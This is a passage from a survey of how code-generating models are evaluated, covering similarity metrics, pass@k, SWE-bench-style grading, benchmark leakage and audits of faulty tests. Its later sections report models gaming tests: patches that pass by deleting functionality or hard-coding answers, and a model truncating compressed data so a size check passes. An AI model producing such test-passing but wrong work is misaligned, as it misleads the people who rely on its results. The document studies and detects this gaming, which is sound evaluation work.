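ChrF came closest to the programmers' judgments on CoNaLa, and ROUGE-L did on HearthStone. The two metrics designed for code, CodeBLEU and RUBY, had no advantage. CoNaLa's one-line answers give them little structure to compare, which may explain their results there, but HearthStone's classes have plenty of structure and CodeBLEU did worst on that dataset. In most of its failures, its scores showed no significant difference between models that the programmers could tell apart.

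Evtikhiev and Sokolov concluded that a gap of less than 2 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, is not meaningful on either CoNaLa or HearthStone without a significance test. On CoNaLa, a gap of less than 5 points was too small to show with 95% certainty which of two models people would prefer. Their detailed results suggest that even these thresholds are too low for BLEU. When the BLEU gap on CoNaLa was significant and between 5 and 10 points, BLEU's ranking differed from the programmers' in 12.0% of pairs. For gaps of 4 points or more on HearthStone, the rankings differed in 27.3% of pairs.

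The thresholds are specific to these two datasets. All 29 HearthStone models derive from two real ones, which the programmers could not confidently separate. No threshold solves the problem that useless code can earn a substantial score. One CoNaLa task asks for code that joins the strings `['a', 'b', 'c']`, and the weakest model's useless answer, `set(['a','b','b'])`, has a BLEU of 48.09. Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that a model producing only outputs of this kind would average about the same as a model that was perfect half the time and scored zero otherwise, though most developers would surely prefer the second.

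### Results on newer models

*Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, May 2026) compares more recent models on functions from real repositories. It tests 16 systems on two Python benchmarks, CallerEval (263 functions) and CoderEval (230). In the fullest setting, the model receives the function's header, a description and another function that calls it. The study reports CodeBLEU, ROUGE-L and the pass rate (pass@1), the share of tasks on which one attempt passes all the tests. CallerGen is the study's own family of small models.

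| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate | CodeBLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CallerEval | GPT-5.2-Codex | 32.55% | 41.07 | 51.88 |
| CallerEval | CallerGen, 0.5 billion parameters | 22.81% | 41.28 | 51.80 |
| CoderEval | CallerGen, 220 million parameters | 21.22% | 23.25 | 33.43 |
| CoderEval | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 8.78% | 29.75 | 33.43 |

On CallerEval, neither similarity score separates two models whose pass rates are almost ten points apart. A reader applying the 2-point rule would rightly not call the small model better, but would miss that it is worse. The CoderEval pair is more troubling because CodeGen leads by 6.5 points on CodeBLEU, more than either of the 2022 thresholds, yet passes less than half as many tasks as the other model.

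CodeBLEU does better at ranking the full set of 16 systems. The rank correlation between CodeBLEU and pass rate is 0.85 on CallerEval and 0.75 on CoderEval, where 1 would mean identical order. CodeBLEU can therefore give a rough idea of whether a model is strong or weak, but it is much less useful for choosing between two candidates, which is the usual reason for consulting a benchmark.

### Closeness to a single reference

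*Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu et al., 2024), which introduced the REPOCOD benchmark, gives two completions from RepoBench that show both kinds of error. In the first, the model and the developer filter a list of image paths with identical logic but name the loop variable differently (`ip` and `image_path`). In the second, they set up part of a neural network with different input sizes (`1024 + 64` and `1024 + 176`).

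| Difference from the reference | Correct? | CodeBLEU | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the loop variable | Yes | 58.06 | 85 |
| One number | No | 76.86 | 98 |

The wrong completion scores higher on both metrics. The result for CodeBLEU is especially disappointing, because its designers meant the syntax and data-flow parts to make up for harmless renaming. (The usual formula for edit similarity gives the renamed line about 72, so Liang and colleagues probably used another variant, but the order is the same.)

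Comparing structure helps when solutions differ only in a variable's name, but it helps little when their designs differ. The two-line version of the shop's `order_total` function returns a `sum` directly, so it has neither the `total` variable nor the loop statement of the longer version. Its text, syntax tree and data flow all differ from the reference. Every metric in this section, except CodeScore when it works without a reference, measures how close an output is to one developer's solution, so a correct answer with a different design scores low.

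Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured how closely similarity tracks behaviour. To study whether models reproduce the logic of their training data in different words, they needed to establish when two functions do the same thing. They gave an open model, OLMo-3-32B, a function's signature and some preceding code, and the model wrote the body. A coding agent then ran the original and new versions on about ten inputs and compared their return values, errors and side effects. Functional similarity is the share of inputs on which all three matched.

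One of the functions calculates a price from the payment method. The original looks up the discount in a dictionary, and the model's version uses a chain of `if` statements. They behaved identically on every input, but BLEU was 0.26 and CodeBLEU 0.30. Another function fetches book ratings from a website. The model copied it almost exactly but replaced a hard-coded key with a variable. CodeBLEU was 0.89 and its data-flow part was 1.00, but the two versions' behavior did not match on any input. This comparison of behavior is strict, since many reviewers would prefer to keep a key out of the code.

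In a study of 4,510 Python functions by Meeus and colleagues, no metric had a correlation above 0.53 with functional similarity. The metrics included BLEU, edit similarity, CodeBLEU and several that compare learned vectors of whole functions, an approach similar to CodeBERTScore. The study attributes the weak correlation partly to the strictness of comparing functions by running them, since only 18.0% of the functions matched on any input. Even among the functions flagged for textual similarity, 66.9% did not behave equivalently. Shared comments and boilerplate can account for much of the textual overlap.

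Grading usually requires a yes-or-no decision, so Meeus and colleagues also counted a function as equivalent if it matched on at least 80% of inputs. Only 89 of the 4,510 functions met that standard. The study then set each metric's threshold so that it wrongly accepted 1% of the non-equivalent functions. Edit similarity identified 26% of the equivalent functions, BLEU 29%, CodeBLEU 34% and the learned vectors 27% to 30%, while the best judge model identified 68%. With so few equivalent functions, the margins of error for BLEU and CodeBLEU overlap widely, so the study offers little evidence that CodeBLEU improves on BLEU.

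In Rust, CodeBLEU found 8% of the equivalent functions, while BLEU found 18%, because CodeBLEU's data-flow extractor read each function's signature but not its body. Teams that use CodeBLEU should check that its data-flow part works for their language.

The Python percentages also make the results look better than they would be in practice. At the 1% threshold, CodeBLEU would accept about 30 of the 89 equivalent functions and about 44 of the 4,421 others, so most of the functions it accepted would be wrong. The share of correct functions would rise on a benchmark where models succeed more often than OLMo-3-32B did here, without a description of what each function should do. But CodeBLEU would still wrongly reject about two thirds of the equivalent functions.

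## Running the code: tests and pass rates

A grader that runs code can accept a correct answer that looks nothing like the reference solution. The two-line version of the shop's `order_total` function shares little text or structure with the longer one, but both return 15 for three units at a price of 5, and a test checks only the return value. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for tests for this reason in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex. They added that developers also judge code by its tests.

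The HumanEval benchmark has 164 tasks, each a stand-alone function. Code inside a repository is harder to run because the grader must first get the rest of the project working.

### Grading a repair step by step

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later repair benchmarks follow. Each of its 2,294 tasks comes from a merged pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers reviewed and added to the code. Each pull request resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. A script splits the pull request by file path. The changes to test files supply the hidden tests, and the remaining changes are the reference solution.

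Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by running the edited test files without the reference solution and then with it. A fail-to-pass test fails the first time and passes the second, so it checks whether a patch resolves the issue. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, so it checks whether a patch breaks something that used to work. Every task needs at least one fail-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues also dropped tasks whose tests call a function or class that the reference solution introduced, because the issue rarely names it and a model could not guess the name.

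Suppose the shop's repository contains the faulty version of `order_total`, which adds price and quantity, and a customer reports a wrong bill. Three tests might sort as follows:

| Test | Expected result | Before the fix | After the fix | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item, price 5, quantity 3 | 15 | 8 (fails) | 15 (passes) | Fail-to-pass |
| One item, price 2, quantity 2 | 4 | 4 (passes) | 4 (passes) | Pass-to-pass |
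| Empty order | 0 | 0 (passes) | 0 (passes) | Pass-to-pass |

The grader then takes a model's patch through seven steps:

1. Restore the repository to its state just before the developer's change.
2. Start the environment for that version, with the right release of Python and the packages that the project depends on.
3. Install the project.
4. Add the hidden tests.
5. Apply the model's patch. If it does not fit the files, correct its formatting automatically and try again.
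6. Run the test files and record which tests pass.
7. Compare the record with the lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

The patch resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes. A missing result counts as a failure, and a patch that still does not fit in step 5 scores 0. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

In the shop's repository, a patch with the two-line `sum` version passes all three tests. A patch that returns `items[0].price * items[0].qty` fixes the reported bill but crashes on an empty order, so it scores 0, the same as a patch that changes nothing.

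This all-or-nothing rule gives no credit for near misses, but the share of tests passed would be a misleading score. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch that changed nothing would pass 98% of the tests on such a task.

The less obvious steps can affect scores too. In one of the 2023 experiments, Claude 2 produced 2,281 patches. Only 988 could be applied to the files, and 302 of those needed the automatic correction. Its low score was therefore partly due to trouble with the patch format, a problem that agents largely avoid when they edit files directly. The choice of tests in step 6 also matters. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer edited, whereas *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) runs the project's whole test suite, which is slower but more likely to reveal damage elsewhere.

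### pass@1 and pass@k

Models usually produce a different output each time, so as well as the pass rate (pass@1), researchers may report pass@k, which is how often at least one of k attempts passes. Chen and colleagues estimate this by making n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counting the c attempts that pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. If three of a model's ten attempts pass and seven fail, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. Pass@8 is 1, because any eight attempts must include a success.

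Simpler ways to estimate pass@k work less well. Making exactly k attempts gives only a 0 or a 1 for each task, so the result fluctuates a lot. Treating an observed pass rate of 0.30 as the true chance of success gives 1 − 0.70⁵ = 0.83 for k = 5. This method's estimates are too low on average because it works as if the same failed attempt could be drawn twice. The formula avoids this bias by averaging over all groups of k attempts, each of which is a fair sample. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100.

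A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks, and it depends on how a model's successes are spread across them. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 0.30. One always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others, so its pass@5 is also 0.30. The other solves every task in three of ten attempts, so its pass@5 is 0.92. The best temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, can also vary with k. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

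A user can't tell from a high pass@k which attempt is right. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of their problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of 100 attempts. When they instead picked the attempt in which the model had the highest average confidence, it solved 44.5%. Someone with a new bug has no hidden tests to pick with. An agent can write its own tests, but these are a poor substitute. In one group of failed repairs that *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) examined, 81% to 100% had passed the agent's own tests but failed the official ones.

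For most repository work, pass@1 is more useful than pass@k, because a developer who receives five patches, one of them probably right, still has five patches to review. The pass@k figure is informative when the user has a trustworthy automatic check. For example, a team with a broken build can re-run the build after each attempt and keep the first patch that works.

Pass@1 can be averaged over several runs of a model, because the formula gives c/n when k is 1. Averaging reduces the noise in single-run scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports results from 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two agent programs. The pass@1 from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

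### Tests for completion and new functions

A repair benchmark gets its tests from the developer's fix. Benchmarks for completion and function writing usually mask existing code for the model to fill in, so they need tests that run the masked part. If no test calls a masked function such as `order_total`, a model can leave the body empty and still pass the project's whole test suite.

RepoEval relies on the projects' existing tests, so its function bodies come from small repositories. The six listed in *RepoCoder* have 14 to 66 Python files each, while the repositories for the line and call tasks, which need no tests, have 157 to 443. For *YABLoCo*, a benchmark of C and C++ functions, Valeev, Garaev and colleagues (2025) used a coverage tool to count how often the tests reached each function, and discarded functions the tests never reached.

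*On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) introduces RepoExec, which uses generated tests. One way to create such a test is to have a model generate an input and then record the reference solution's output.

With tests made this way, a benchmark depends less on what developers happened to test, but the reference counts as correct by definition. If the reference has a bug or returns a list in an arbitrary order, a test may pass only code that has the same bug or returns the same order.

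Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a function fits well into its repository. Hai and colleagues found that models without instruction training often produced working functions by rewriting code the repository already contained. They therefore added a metric, the Dependency Invocation Rate, to measure how much an output uses the project's existing functions. Models trained to follow instructions made better use of these functions but sometimes added needless complexity.

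HumanEvo applies SWE-bench's method to function writing. In *Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) took 200 Python and 200 Java functions from merged pull requests and required at least one fail-to-pass test for each. They run the project's whole test suite because a new function may break other parts of the program.

They treat a fail-to-pass test as proof that the tests cover the function. This proof is weaker for a new function than for a repair. Before `order_total` exists, every test that calls it fails, including the one with a price of 2 and a quantity of 2. That test would count as fail-to-pass, yet a function that adds the two numbers would pass it. Checking that the tests reach a function has the same limitation, because a test can run a line of code and still pass when that line is wrong. Audits have found many faulty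 tests in established benchmarks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

### Keeping old projects running

An old version of a project is easy to restore but may not be easy to run. *BeyondSWE* (2026) lists the usual obstacles: packages that are no longer available, changed interfaces, and missing system libraries. *daVinci-Env* (2026) also lists frequent timeouts while packages download.

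Jimenez and colleagues built one environment by hand for each release of each project, after reading its installation instructions. A separate environment for every task would have been more reliable but too much work, and a single one per project would not have suited the older releases. Agents now do much of this work. In *BeyondSWE*, an agent starts from a bare Linux system and installs whatever is missing until the project's existing tests run. The commands that worked then become a recipe for a Docker image, a stored copy of the whole environment. *SWE-World* (2026) points out that large collections of these images are expensive to store, manage and distribute.

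The test environment can also cause a false reject. Graders increasingly block internet access so that an agent cannot download the published fix, and they supply the necessary packages in advance. If they supply only the packages that the reference solution uses, a correct patch that needs another version cannot be built. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reconstructed such a grader and tried it on 15 patches that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Pro. It rejected six of them, and all six passed once the packages they needed were available. On one of the tasks, patches from three models used versions of a package that the reference did not use.

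Ding and colleagues picked these tasks because the reference solution changed a package version, so six in 15 can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. In a broader sample, they cut off only network access, and none of the 59 accepted patches affected by this change failed.

Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks that they cannot run. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because the other 16 need network access or have incompatible package versions. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, while Anthropic's later releases use all 500. Leaving tasks out usually has little effect on scores. Excluding the 16 tasks that Epoch AI omits would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the extreme case, the score of a model that solved all the other tasks and none of these 16 would rise by 3.2 points.

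### Verdicts that change when nothing else does

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code has not changed. To find flaky tests, *SWE-rebench V2* runs each task three times and *BeyondSWE* runs each task five times. Both discard tasks whose results vary.

Ding and colleagues measured how much instability remains in practice. They regraded the patches behind 1,929 recorded results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself and keeps the versions that do well on SWE-bench Verified. For 23 of them (1.2%), all six new runs gave a different verdict from the recorded one, though seven of these differences disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the Docker images changed 16 verdicts. None of these differences changed which version of the agent scored best.

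Regrading the same patch therefore seems fairly reliable, at least for this benchmark. The larger differences that Bjarnason and colleagues found probably arise because an agent writes a different patch on each run.

The computer an agent runs on can influence what it writes. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises experiments in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest and the largest. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented spurious crashes. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before. A gap of a few points between two models means little if they ran on different machines.

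### Which projects get into a benchmark

Running tests also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests and kept 2.5% of them. The others failed a requirement such as resolving an issue, changing the tests or installing without errors. All the tasks are in Python, and 37% come from one project, the web framework Django. A SWE-bench score therefore measures how well a model repairs popular, well-tested Python libraries. It is weaker evidence of how the model would perform on a project with few tests, where it has less to check its work against.

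Later benchmarks cover more languages, but very large projects remain difficult. Valeev and colleagues chose four big C and C++ repositories and rejected others, including the Linux kernel, because they were extraordinarily complex. Their benchmark has only 215 functions, but grading took up to several hours on a single machine.

### Code from the future

Many benchmarks take a function from the latest version of a project and give the model the rest of that version as context. That context may include code written after the function. Zheng and colleagues give the example of `register_lookup`, which was added to a project in 2019. A very similar function, `register_instance_lookup`, was added in 2022, and a model given it as context can copy most of the answer. The latest version may also lack useful code that developers have since deleted.

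HumanEvo restores each project to its state before the target function was added. Given passages retrieved from the project, GPT-4 passed 34.5% of the Python tasks with the latest version and 26.5% with the restored one, a relative drop of 23%. Across seven models, two languages and several ways of choosing context, the drops ranged from 10.0% to 61.1%. Code missing from the latest version had a smaller effect than code added later. CodeLlama-7B solved 21 Python tasks only with the latest version and seven only with the restored one.

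These models are now old, but the result is still a reason to read such scores with caution. The seven models ranked in nearly the same order with retrieved passages, so the leak distorted their absolute scores much more than their ranking.

SWE-bench restores the old files, but an agent that can run commands may still find the fix in the project's version history or online. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the issue and blocks network access. When Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, took similar precautions on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

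### Where running the code is still impractical

Automatic environment construction has improved but still fails often. In February 2026, *DockSmith* (2026) reported the best result to date on the Multi-Docker-Eval benchmark, with working fail-to-pass tests for 39.72% of tasks. Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby projects were easier, while C, C++, Java and Rust projects often failed because of their compilers and system libraries. In November, *EnvAgent* (2026) produced environments that could be built and run for 66.7% to 90.7% of 54 scientific repositories, depending on the model. Building and running an environment is much easier than getting working tests, so the two results do not show how fast the field is improving.

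Completion benchmarks that take a few lines from each of many repositories remain poorly suited to scoring by execution, which is why *Green AI* still used similarity scores for its repository tasks in September 2026.

Companies face a similar problem when they want to compare agents on their own code. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, point out that nobody knows in advance whether a past change has tests, whether those tests cover it, or what a working environment will cost. The company pays that cost again for every repository. They propose grading patches without running them, but found that this misses some defects that stop the code from working. For example, a patch may change a function's arguments but leave some calls in the old form, which a reader can overlook but a test that runs those calls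 would catch.

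## Tests that accept wrong code and reject correct code

If the shop's only test uses a price of 2 and a quantity of 2, the wrong line `total = price + qty` passes it, which is a false accept. Tests can also produce false rejects. Suppose the developer fixed the bill by moving the multiplication into a new helper function, `line_total`, and the hidden tests import that helper. The two-line version that uses `sum` charges every customer correctly but doesn't define `line_total`, so the import fails and the patch scores 0.

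Both errors occur because a benchmark defines correctness using tests that a developer wrote to confirm one particular fix.

### Passing but wrong patches before language models

Researchers met the problem of false accepts long before models could write patches. Programs such as GenProg repaired bugs by trial and error: they edited the code, ran the tests and kept any edit that passed. Researchers call such a patch "plausible", because it may still be wrong. In 2015 Qi and colleagues checked the plausible patches of three such systems, and *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) gives their counts:

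| System | Plausible patches | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 27 | 3 |

Most of the plausible patches, including all the correct ones, only deleted functionality. For example, if the shop's program crashes whenever it applies a discount, removing discounts stops the crash, and the patch passes unless another test checks a discounted price. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only remove functionality. According to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), Kali produced at least as many correct patches as the three more elaborate systems.

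A language model reads the bug report and usually tries to fix the problem it describes, so a much larger share of its passing patches is correct. But benchmarks still take their tests from developers' fixes, and later audits have found that these tests sometimes accept wrong code and sometimes reject correct code.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

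Of the 138 tasks reviewed, 59.4% were found to have serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task description left out. Another 5.1% had other problems.

One task with over-strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, so that a parameter declared as a string appears as one in the diagram. The developer's patch added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which the issue never mentions. A model could add correct type-hint handling to an existing function and still fail, because Python stops at the missing import before it runs any test in the file. OpenAI's 2024 review was meant to remove tasks with over-specific tests, but it evidently missed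 this one.

The other main flaw is that tests can reject correct code, as in a task from sympy, a mathematics library. The developer's pull request fixed three separate issues with one function, `nthroot_mod`. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed on the other two.

The 59.4% figure is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. That is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had previously estimated. The true share of faulty tasks is probably higher still, because tests that accept wrong patches make a task easier to pass, and an audit of difficult tasks would have missed most tasks with such tests.

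If those 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6%. But a model that has memorized the developer's fix can pass over-strict tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

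OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of the original fixes. For one task, Gemini produced the exact new pattern for validating usernames and the line numbers of the change from the task's identifier alone.

Remembering the fix especially helps a model when a test is too strict. A model that has never seen the fix may solve the problem under a different name and fail, while a weaker model that remembers the name passes. The 31 successes may not all have come from memory, since a model can also guess a conventional name such as `get_annotation`. `edit_only` is stronger evidence of memory because the model recalls the name in its own reasoning.

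OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding less memorisation there and no model that had reproduced a complete fix word for word. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated each one inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI derived its estimate of about 30% from these two results.

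This audit also covered weak tests. The engineers named low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. The other categories were over-strict tests, descriptions that omitted requirements, and descriptions that misled the model.

A broken task can therefore be easy to pass. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, good guesses or memory. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so outsiders can't tell which broken tasks a model passed or recalculate scores without them.

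Datacurve, which makes the benchmark DeepSWE, estimated how often the tests in DeepSWE and a rival benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, misgrade patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran 10 model configurations three times on every task, and asked a judge model whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests. Datacurve has an interest in this comparison, and it relied on a model's opinion to decide which patches were correct.

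Its SWE-bench Pro figures are still useful for showing how the two errors combine. Suppose a model truly solves 60% of the tasks. The tests accept 76% of its correct patches, which adds 45.6 points to its score, and 8.5% of its wrong ones, which adds 3.4 points. Its measured score is therefore 49%, which is 11 points too low. The errors cancel out only for a model that solves about 26% of the tasks. Above that rate, false rejects outnumber false accepts, and the score falls further below the true rate as the model improves. The calculation assumes that the error rates are the same for every model, which is doubtful if some models have memorized the fixes.

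### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

A benchmark has to hide its tests, because a model could otherwise write code that satisfies only them, but that is no reason to hide its requirements. *Relic* (2026) illustrates the difference with file formats. If a specification requires a program to read any valid JSON file, a JSON file the model has never seen is a fair hidden test. If the specification requires JSON and CSV but the tests also use YAML, the benchmark has added an unpublished requirement. The same is true if the specification requires an error log but the tests accept only one exact message.

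Finding such requirements by expert review is expensive. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) automates the search using only the specification and the hidden tests, not the reference solution. For each task, two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, separately assess whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write would pass. Each judge lists what the tests require and classifies each requirement as stated in the specification, implied by existing code or convention, or left open. For each requirement left open, the judge describes a reasonable fix that would fail.

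Each judge then scores the task from 1 to 4. A score of 3 means the tests allow only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message or order. A score of 4 means they depend on details of the developer's fix, such as a private function or a new name. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task only if both judges give it at least 3.

In one flagged Django task, a date field crashes when a user submits a very large year. The issue is a request to stop the crash, but the test also requires the field to return the string `0-0-0`. A fix that returns what the user submitted, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would fail the test.

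Aggarwal and Hu checked the method on 206 tasks, using earlier evidence to decide which flags were right. The two judges together flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had found over-strict. They also flagged 4% of the tasks that annotators and agents' results both suggested were fine. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the fine tasks, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 alone did as well as the pair. The false-flag rate comes only from SWE-bench Verified, because Aggarwal and Hu had no comparable set of sound tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

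On the full benchmarks, the method flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). OpenAI's percentages work out to 75 tasks with over-strict tests or unstated features in SWE-bench Verified. The higher count of 117 is plausible because the judges also examined tasks that o3 could solve, and because 78 of the 117 flags are for the milder score of 3.

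The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also regraded old patches. After Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the unjustified requirements in the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 failed patches passed. Counting these as solved would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's total, raising its score by up to 12 percentage points.

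Wrong patches can also pass loosened tests. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Some of the patches in the 61% are therefore probably wrong, and 12 points is best treated as an upper estimate. But the gap between 61% and 29% suggests that the judges did find real false rejects.

Some newer benchmarks screen for hidden requirements before release. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives an example in which the tests import `_r_quote`, a helper that the developer happened to add. In another example, the tests expect each version number to have exactly two parts, although `(2, 18, 1)` would be an equally good reading of 2.18.1. Four people reviewed the tests for 50 bugs from the finished benchmark. All four approved the tests for 47 of the bugs, and three of the four approved the tests for the rest.

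*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) keeps a specification only if three models from different companies agree that it covers everything the hidden tests need. Of its 4,404 specifications, 575 met this standard even though no agent had solved them in blind attempts. A task that every model fails is worth auditing, but the failures alone don't show that its tests are unfair. The paper acknowledges that its check is weakened because the writers and reviewers of the specifications had seen the tests and may have found a requirement obvious for that reason.

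Another remedy is to tell the model every detail the tests depend on. *FeatureArc* supplies an interface contract with the necessary names, function signatures, constants and error messages. SWE-bench Pro also lists requirements and interfaces, yet the judges flagged more than a third of its tasks, so it is hard to make such lists complete.

Over-specified instructions also make the work less realistic. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives the example of a SWE-bench Pro instruction with 6,008 characters and about 39 code symbols. A colleague asking for a feature would leave most of those decisions to the engineer. Senior SWE-Bench uses shorter requests and has an agent write behavioural tests to fit each submitted solution, following recipes designed by experts. This should reduce false rejections, but two models may face different tests on the same task, so their scores are comparable only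 if the agent is equally strict with both.

### Making a suite stricter

False accepts are easier to prove than false rejects. Aggarwal and Hu point out that one wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test suite is weak, while a patch that fails may be either wrong or unfairly rejected. Researchers can therefore look for weak tests by deliberately writing wrong code, a technique called mutation testing.

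Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, apply it to SWE-bench Verified with a system called PROBE. On the shop's program, it would work as follows:

1. Make a small change to the behaviour of the reference solution, such as replacing `*` with `+`. PROBE has 32 fixed types of edit and also asks a model, GPT-5-mini, to write plausible mistakes.
2. Discard versions that differ only in comments, formatting or names, or that a model classifies as equivalent to the original.
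3. Run the existing tests on the remaining versions. If the only test has a price of 2 and a quantity of 2, the version with `+` survives.
4. Ask the model for a test that the reference passes and the survivor fails, for example a price of 5 and a quantity of 3.
5. Run the new test on harmless rewrites of the reference, with renamed variables or rearranged loops. Discard the test if any of them fails, or if a model considers it specific to the developer's implementation.

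At least one wrong version passed the existing tests on 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). This figure makes the tests look worse than they are in practice, because GPT-5-mini wrote most of the passing versions after seeing the tests, with instructions to make mistakes that would probably pass. With the fixed edits, which were not tailored to the tests, a wrong version passed on only 10% of the tasks.

PROBE added 1,014 tests to 211 tasks, and the scores of ten leading agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The new tests rejected 329 patches, about 8.5% of those that had passed the original tests. In one case, an agent changed how Django's `escape()` function formats text but didn't update `urlize()`, which has to reverse that formatting before it processes links. The original tests checked only `escape()`. Li and colleagues examined 66 of the rejected patches and judged 65 wrong and one ambiguous.

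The most common gap was that tests tried too few inputs, which happened in 55.8% of a sample of tasks with survivors. For instance, a test of encrypted database connections checked only one security setting. PROBE doesn't find every gap. UTBoost, an earlier system for adding tests, rejected 129 of the same agents' patches, and only 14 of these were among PROBE's 329.

PROBE writes its tests before seeing any agent's patch, so it has to anticipate the mistakes agents will make. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from patches that have already passed. An agent breaks the task description into requirements and looks for ones the patch may violate, focusing on code that the existing tests never run and on signs of cheating, such as hard-coded answers. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the patch and pass on the reference. The patch counts as refuted only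 if a second agent confirms that the description requires the tested behaviour.

One refuted patch was for a task involving compressed snapshots. The official test checked only that one snapshot was smaller than another, so the model cut the end off the compressed data. This made the snapshot smaller but left it an invalid compressed file.

TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%) from five benchmarks. Nearly two thirds of the patches came from DeepSWE, so the overall figure says little about the others. The three largest sets gave these results:

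| Benchmark | Passing patches | Refuted | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
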